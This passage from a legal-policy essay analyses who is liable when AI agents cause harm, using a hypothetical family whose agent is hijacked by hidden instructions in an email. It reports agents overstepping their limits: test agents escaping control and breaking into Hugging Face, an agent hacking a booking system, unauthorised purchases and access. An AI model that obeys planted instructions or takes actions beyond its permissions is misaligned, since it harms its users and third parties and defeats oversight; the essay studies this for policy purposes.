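On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which AI developers probably commit deception if they steer a model's answers towards goals users don't expect without clearly disclosing it. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller accuses the agency of repeating a past mistake. He objects that the FTC identified no false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that choosing what a chatbot says is editing, which the First Amendment protects. He notes that in 2004 the FTC refused to judge whether Fox News was "fair and balanced". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also wants the proposal withdrawn. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth".

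The critics seem right about that proposal. Their argument is weak against an order on payments, because an agent that sends $1,800 to a stranger isn't expressing an opinion, and the injury is easy to find. A different complaint does apply to agents, which is that the FTC has made most of its software policy through settlements. Companies sign them because a fight would cost more, so the FTC's legal theories can spread without a judge examining them. LabMD fought the FTC and won, but it had already gone out of business by then. Clear rules in advance would be fairer, but the FTC's procedure for writing them takes years.

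### California's suit against OpenAI

States can act without waiting for federal agencies. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its test agents broke into Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which lets a state stop conduct that interferes with the rights of the public at large.

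The state alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and was "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but removes them from models it is testing, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The company also admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

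Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident.

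Courts disagree about whether nuisance law should apply to products. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was poisonous, and required them to pay for its removal from older houses. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Oklahoma overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it didn't want nuisance law to absorb product liability law. California is the better place to bring a nuisance claim over a product. But the complaint is mostly about how OpenAI tests its models, and it would need different facts to cover a released agent that obeys strangers' emails.

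### The consumer groups' suit

Four days earlier, the non-profits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI had asked the same court for a much more drastic remedy. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. They list incidents in which agents acted without human direction, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote the companies' leaders on the danger of catastrophe, and argue that nobody has a reliable way to control these systems.

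The groups want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). A judge can forbid unfair practices under this law, but an order to freeze much of an industry would be extraordinary. A court that found a practice unlawful would more likely require specific precautions. A general freeze could even hurt people like the Harlans by blocking a retrained model that resists hidden instructions.

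The groups must also show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property themselves, although the Supreme Court of California ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by spending its resources to counter the practice it complains of. The attorney general does not have to show such a loss, and only public prosecutors can collect the law's civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

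A household that brings a private claim can recover money the defendant took from it, but not general compensation. Nina might get back her $20 subscription fees, but she could not recover the $1,800 from the company because that money went to the fraudster.

### When the agent holds the card

The family's best chance of recovering the $1,800 may be under the rules on payment fraud, which apply to banks and card issuers. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and bank transfers. It usually limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if they promptly report a stolen card or password, and it requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

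A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without authority and the customer gets no benefit, unless the customer gave that person the card or password. Under the official commentary, a customer who gives a relative access to an account is fully liable if the relative takes more than agreed, until the customer tells the bank to stop honouring the relative's transfers.

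A bank would argue that the agent, or the company running it, is in the relative's position. Nina would answer that the fraudster started the transfer and used her agent to do it, as a thief might use a stolen password. Her answer is sensible, but the commentary favours the bank, and no court appears to have applied the commentary to an agent. Ferguson's view that an agent is only a tool would weaken her case, because the bank could then say that the payment came from Nina.

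A separate law for credit cards caps the holder's loss from unauthorised use at $50, but treats a charge as authorised if the person making it appeared to have authority. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation* (1991), a company had let a pilot use its fuel card for certain flights, and he bought fuel for others. A federal appeals court made the company pay because sellers had no way to know about the limit. A shop is in much the same position when an agent uses a saved card. Nina could do better by disputing the charge as payment for a service she never received, since the fraudulent photo company stored nothing. She has to write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge.

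In Europe the payment might never have gone through. Banks there generally must ask customers to confirm an online payment with two separate proofs, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and must tie the confirmation to the amount and the payee. Some payments are exempt, including small ones, but $1,800 normally wouldn't be. A bank that doesn't ask for this confirmation bears the loss unless the customer acted fraudulently. The protection depends on keeping the agent away from the second proof, because an agent that can read the codes a bank sends by text message could approve its own payments.

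Britain goes further in protecting people tricked into sending a bank transfer. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most of these victims, up to £85,000. If Nina's aunt Ruth sent $600 because the hijacked agent asked her for a loan, a British bank would probably refund her, but an American one probably would not. The British rules were written for cases where a criminal deceives a person, so it is less clear whether they apply when the criminal deceives only the person's agent. They also don't cover card payments.

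### European authorities

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation covers any "item" that consumers are likely to use, even if the maker didn't intend it for them and charges nothing. Steinberger's hobbyist disclaimer would therefore make little difference here either. "Item" probably includes software, though no court appears to have decided this. Authorities must consider a product's defences against malicious outsiders and its ability to learn, where these affect safety. But the supply still has to be commercial, so OpenClaw's foundation is probably exempt again, and the Regulation still protects only people's health and safety.

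National market surveillance authorities enforce the regulation. They can test products and order their withdrawal, and they have sometimes stretched the idea of safety to cover insecure data. In 2019 an alert from Iceland led to the recall of a children's smartwatch, the Safe-KID-One, because its poor security let strangers call or track the child wearing it. The CPSC might have reached the same result, since a stranger who can find a child is a physical danger, but a watch that only leaked its owner's bank details would have been outside the agency's remit.

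The AI Act adds a wider test, which lets national authorities act against an AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data and property, so an authority could in principle order a company to correct an agent that deletes people's files. This is the most promising power in either jurisdiction for a case like the Harlans', although nobody seems to have used it that way.

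The European Commission has been able to enforce its own powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce serious risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because these powers concern the model, the Commission could press an AI company to make its model better at resisting hidden instructions, while national authorities would deal with a harness that gives a sound model unlimited access to a payment card.

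### Britain and China

Since April 2024, British law has required makers of connected consumer devices to avoid universal default passwords, provide a contact for reporting flaws and say how long they will supply security updates. The rules cover phones but not ordinary laptops, where a locally installed agent is most likely to run. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court, a far stronger power than the FTC has against a first offence.

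Section 46 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 would help the Harlans most directly. If paid-for digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and the trader could have prevented this with reasonable care, the trader must repair the damage or pay compensation. Parliament presumably had viruses and faulty downloads in mind, but the section fits the deleted photographs almost exactly.

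China has approached OpenClaw mainly as a security problem. On 5 February 2026 its industry ministry warned that badly configured installations were exposed to attack, and advised users to check their connections to the public internet and tighten access controls. In March, officials told state-run banks and government offices not to install it on work computers. Meanwhile, local governments were promoting it, and a district of Shenzhen offered subsidies to companies building on it.

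This approach was quick, and officials didn't first have to decide whether OpenClaw was a product or who its manufacturer was. Warnings and workplace bans don't require a defendant, which is an advantage with free software. But they give private households advice and no repair, and an American or European government would find it harder to impose such a ban outside its own offices.

### Who could act for the Harlans

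The table below applies to the hosted agent case, in which hidden text leads to the theft of $1,800 and the deletion of photographs. Most of the gaps are wider in the free version.

| Agency | Hazards it covers | Main powers | Gap in the Harlans' case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC | Death, injury and illness from consumer products | Recalls, safety rules, public warnings | No bodily injury, and software may not be an "article" |
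| FTC | Unfair or deceptive practices, including financial harm | Orders to patch, notify and change practices | Refunds are difficult, first offences rarely bring fines, and charities are outside its reach |
| California's attorney general | Unfair business practices and public nuisances | Injunctions and civil penalties | The current suit is about testing, and penalties don't compensate victims |
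| US banking regulators | Unauthorised payments | Enforcement of refund duties on banks and card issuers | Payments by an agent to which the customer gave access may count as authorised |
| National authorities in the EU | Product safety, cybersecurity, and AI risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Corrections, withdrawals and recalls | Product safety law excludes purely financial loss, and the wider AI power is untested |
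| European Commission | Serious risks from general-purpose models | Evaluations, restrictions, recalls and large fines | Harnesses and permission settings are outside these powers |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Breaches of consumer law | Direct fines and orders | The family may still have to claim its own losses in court |
| China's industry ministry | Cybersecurity | Warnings and technical guidance | Households have to protect themselves |

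## Other legal models: agency law, strict liability and licensing

Under product liability law, the Harlans have a reasonable chance of compensation for their photographs but almost none for the stolen $1,800. Other branches of law would treat the same email differently, and several bills in Congress would change product liability law.

### Treating the software as an employee

Under agency law, one person (the principal) can authorize another (the agent) to act for them. When a clerk orders stock with a shop's authority, for example, the order binds the shop. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, an employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit on the job, however carefully it chose and supervised them.

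The American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement of agency law reserves the role of agent for persons and treats software as a tool of whoever uses it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Courts could still apply agency rules to software by analogy, and Mukherjee and Chang point to a Roman precedent. Roman slaves had no legal personality, but a master could let one trade with a fund called the peculium. The master owed creditors no more than the fund was worth unless he had ordered the transaction himself. Giving a personal agent a prepaid card with $200 on it would limit a household's losses in much the same way.

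The hard part of applying agency law is deciding what falls within the agent's authority. An English judge explained in 1834 that a master isn't liable when a servant is "on a frolic of his own". A court can usually tell whether a driver was delivering parcels or visiting a friend, because drivers have private purposes. Software has no private purposes, so the court has to rely on the owner's instructions and settings. Yao likens an agent that drifts from its task unprompted to a servant on a frolic.

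An agent that goes too far in pursuing its user's goal is a harder case than one that departs from it. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), an Australian wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full, and his agent allegedly got him one by hacking the booking system and removing another customer. If a human assistant had done this to please an employer, the employer would probably have to pay. By that analogy, the user would be liable for a method he never imagined, and the company that built the agent would pay nothing.

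Agency law mostly determines what a principal owes to outsiders, and the Harlans are the principals. An employer whose bookkeeper pays a forged invoice bears the loss but can sue the bookkeeper for carelessness, whereas the Harlans can't sue a program.

They could instead argue that the company behind the $20 service is their agent. Someone who agrees to act for another must take reasonable care and stay within the authority given, and generally owes compensation for money paid out without it. This claim would cover the $1,800 without requiring a defect or damaged property. The company would answer that it licensed software and never agreed to act for anyone, and its terms of service would probably support that. It would also cite "always allow" as authority to pay.

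Congress could create such a duty. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It would let people designate software agents to deal with large online platforms on their behalf "and in their best interests" (DLA Piper, 2026). The bill mainly aims to promote competition, but a duty to serve the user's interests would be hard to reconcile with paying a fraudster from the user's card.

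### Contracts that an agent makes

The law on automated purchases is clearer. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 also requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it binds. The 1999 act's drafters foresaw that AI might let programs act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the act accordingly.

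If Nina Harlan's agent orders two sofas instead of one, she has probably bought two sofas. The 1999 act lets people undo some of their own mistakes made while dealing with another party's program, but it doesn't clearly cover an error by the buyer's software.

The same principle binds companies. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts how a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misstated the rules for bereavement fares. It also describes users who got a car dealer's chatbot to offer a Chevrolet worth about $70,000 for $1. A court would probably not enforce that sale, because a buyer can't take advantage of an obvious mistake in an offer.

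Less obvious mistakes are riskier. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a trading platform malfunctioned and a customer's program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the trades because the customer's programmer hadn't known that anyone would be trading by mistake. That test depends on somebody having written the program's rules, and nobody wrote the rule that led an agent to agree to Sebastian Heyneman's Davos sponsorship. Whether Heyneman was bound would depend on whether his conduct had given the organisers good reason to think that the agent could commit him. Yao notes that the ordinary language of authority can support either answer in that case.

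Contract law makes the owner pay for an agent's ordinary mistakes, unless the seller knew or should have known of them. This protects shops, which can't see an agent's instructions, but it gives the agent's maker little incentive to prevent such mistakes.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict product liability still requires a defect. An older form of strict liability doesn't, and it goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which the House of Lords held a mill owner liable after water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. American courts apply the idea to activities such as blasting. Under the 2010 Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

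- it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care;
- it is not a matter of common usage.

The claimant then has to show only that this risk caused the harm.

A court would probably not apply the rule to the Harlans' case. The best argument for applying it to agents is that nobody can make a model immune to hidden instructions, but reasonable care covers the whole system, and keeping deleted files for 30 days would have saved the photographs. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a rail car near Chicago, and a federal appeals court likewise refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak.

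Whether agents are in common usage is a closer question. Meta reported 10 million Muse accounts in the US and Canada, equal to less than 3% of the population. If agents become as ordinary as cars, they will no longer meet the condition that the activity be uncommon, however many accidents they cause.

The other limits are firmer. Physical harm means bodily injury or damage to land or tangible property, so the $1,800 is excluded and the photographs may not qualify. The Restatement also denies strict liability to people who came into contact with the activity to benefit from it, as Nina did. Her aunt Ruth, who never chose the agent, could still use the rule. But it holds whoever carries on the activity liable, and with the free agent that could be Nina.

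Supporters of strict liability argue that negligence law gives a careful company little reason to ask whether a risky feature is worth offering, because victims bear the losses from accidents that reasonable care wouldn't have prevented. A company that had to pay for every accident might decide not to let its agent make unlimited payments. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous activities, mainly because of catastrophic risks. Herbosch warns against holding developers and users liable too readily, because early AI products may bring society benefits that their makers can't charge for.

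The economic argument seems sound for agents that control machinery or attack computer systems. It is weak for household assistants, because cheap precautions would prevent most of the damage and the people harmed are usually the customers themselves.

### Licensing, certification and insurance

Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sorts policies for harm caused by agents into three approaches. The "stick" is ordinary tort liability. The "carrot" gives companies immunity from liability if they accept outside audits and disclose how their systems work. The "net" is a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault. Haykel wants policymakers to study how to combine them.

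One of Haykel's examples shows why liability alone may not be enough. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against unapproved purchases. No lawyer would take a case over $31.43, and the reporter might struggle to prove that OpenAI was careless.

A no-fault fund could pay such claims quickly. Since 1988 the United States has compensated people injured by routine vaccines using a small tax on each dose. In the earlier example, each user could expect losses of $40 a year, so a fund for agents would need about $3.33 a month from each subscriber, plus running costs. It would pay the Harlans for both losses if its rules covered financial losses. It would also attract false claims and do little to improve agents unless makers with bad records paid more.

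Immunity for developers would help the Harlans least, because it would end their claim. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to shield developers from civil liability if they publish their models' design specifications, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025). The bill concerns tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use for their clients, so it would not cover a family's agent. Immunity makes more sense for professional tools, because a professional stands between the software and the client.

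Under licensing, a maker needs approval before it sells a product, as a drug company does. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced models to submit information to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment (Reason, 2025). The tests would look for dangers such as threats to critical infrastructure or loss of control. An agent whose model passed every test could still pay a fraudulent bill, because the payment depends largely on the harness and its settings.

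A licence for household agents would have to cover both the model and the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Each new model would need another approval, possibly every few months, which large companies could afford more easily than small ones. Nobody could enforce the licensing requirement against a fork that its developers had abandoned.

Certification is lighter than licensing. Private laboratories have tested electrical goods for more than a century, and many shops won't stock a heater without a laboratory's mark. A laboratory could test whether an agent asks before paying a new payee and whether it can restore deleted files. Both are properties of the harness, which changes less often than the model, so a certificate could stay useful for a while.

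Compulsory insurance would ensure there is money to pay a judgment, as it does for cars. An insurer might also charge more for an agent that can make unlimited payments, which would give its maker a reason to set a limit by default. But insurers price risk from past claims, and nobody yet knows how often agents fail. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from business liability policies, which suggests that some would rather not cover it.

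| Model | Who pays | What someone must prove | What it pushes the maker to do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | The maker | A defect that caused covered damage | Build safer defaults | The $1,800 |
| Agency law, with the owner as principal | The owner | The act fell within the agent's authority | Very little | The family's own losses |
| Agency law, with the hosting company as agent | The company | It agreed to act for the family and was careless or exceeded its authority | Confirm payments, or disclaim the role | Free agents |
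| Abnormally dangerous activity | Whoever carries on the activity | High risk despite care, uncommon use and physical harm | Drop risky features as well as take care | Nina's losses and all purely financial loss |
| Licensing or certification | The maker, for testing | The maker shows beforehand that the agent is safe | Test before release | Compensation, and unlicensed copies |
| Immunity in exchange for audits | The victim | The maker shows that it met the conditions | Disclose and accept audits | Compensation |
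| No-fault fund | Users or makers, through a levy | The agent caused the loss | Little, unless the levy follows its record | Free agents that pay no levy |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, and customers through prices | Whatever the liability rule requires | Adopt the insurer's safeguards | Losses that the liability rule excludes |

Only agency law applied to the company, or a generously drafted fund, would repay the $1,800, and neither exists for agents today.

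### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, would keep product liability but remove several of its limits. It would make any AI system a "covered product", ending the argument over whether a hosted agent is a service. Its definition of harm includes damage to other property, physical injury, emotional distress, and "financial or reputational injury", so the family could claim the $1,800.

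A developer would be liable on any of four grounds:

1. it failed to take reasonable care in the design;
2. it failed to take reasonable care over instructions and warnings;
3. the system didn't live up to an express promise;
4. the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

The fourth ground imposes strict liability. Under the first, a claimant must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill doesn't clearly apply that requirement to the fourth ground or define "defective" there, so courts would have to decide whether claimants can avoid this proof by suing under strict liability. The bill also treats the choice of training data as part of the design, which conflicts with Herbosch's proposal to treat bad data as a manufacturing defect.

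A deployer is anyone who uses or operates the system, even for personal purposes, so Nina is one. A deployer is liable as a developer only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it in a way that causes the harm. Using the system as the developer intended is neither, so clicking a button the company supplied would not make Nina liable as a developer, but her nephew Dean's false invoices would probably count as misuse.

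The bill could hurt households and volunteers. If victims can't recover damages from the developer, for example because it is insolvent, a court may hold the deployer liable instead. Ruth could then sue Nina over a defect that Nina couldn't have found in a free agent she didn't write. The sponsors probably had businesses in mind, and an exception for personal use would fix this. The bill also has no exemption for open-source software, and it defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system. On a literal reading, a volunteer who contributed code to OpenClaw is a developer.

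The Act would also help ordinary claimants by letting courts award lawyers' fees, which matters when the loss is only $1,800, and by making terms of service that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable. It would apply to lawsuits filed after it passed, even if the harm happened earlier.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and doesn't appear to have moved since. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it as "Introduced" at the end of August 2026. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

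### The Senate proposals of September 2026

Hawley made the product argument again at the Senate hearing on 30 September. According to Roll Call, he told senators, "At the end of the day, they're a product," and said that people who make a product recklessly should be held responsible for the damage.

His new bill with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would nevertheless amend the main federal hacking law, not product law. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

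The "should have known" standard would remove the problem of intent that Paul Ohm described at the hearing. It would also allow criminal punishment for something close to carelessness, and American law usually reserves such punishment for cases such as fatal accidents. The bill would fit the Australian fitness class better than the Harlans' case, because the Harlans' agent used permissions that Nina had given it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced the bill, while Roll Call and LaCasse described it as planned.

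A week later Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). That could help Ruth more than Nina. Senators had also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Regulators could enforce such a duty before anyone was hurt, but the talks concerned catastrophes, not smaller harms such as the loss of a family's photographs.

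### Objections and replies

At the hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Hawley's critics fear that liability would slow American companies while their rivals pay nothing. But liability applies to products sold in the United States, whoever makes them, and the AI LEAD Act would bar foreign developers from the market unless they appointed a US resident to receive lawsuits. This argument works well for a hosted service from Shenzhen but poorly for a free program that anyone can download.

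Companies also argue that liability discourages innovation. A summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee responds that the AI LEAD Act lets companies choose their own precautions. This only partly answers the objection, since a company may find a vague duty more expensive than a precise one. A better reply is that the precautions at issue in most household cases, such as delaying payments to new payees, cost very little.

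Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents. Relying on lawsuits makes sense only if courts can compensate for the loss, and they mostly can't compensate for stolen money. The day before the hearing, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the Harlans could not sue anyone for breaking them.

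Companies have a stronger complaint about inconsistent state laws. The AI LEAD Act's sponsors promise predictability, but the bill would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states adopt stronger protections. A company selling one agent nationwide could still face different rules in every state.
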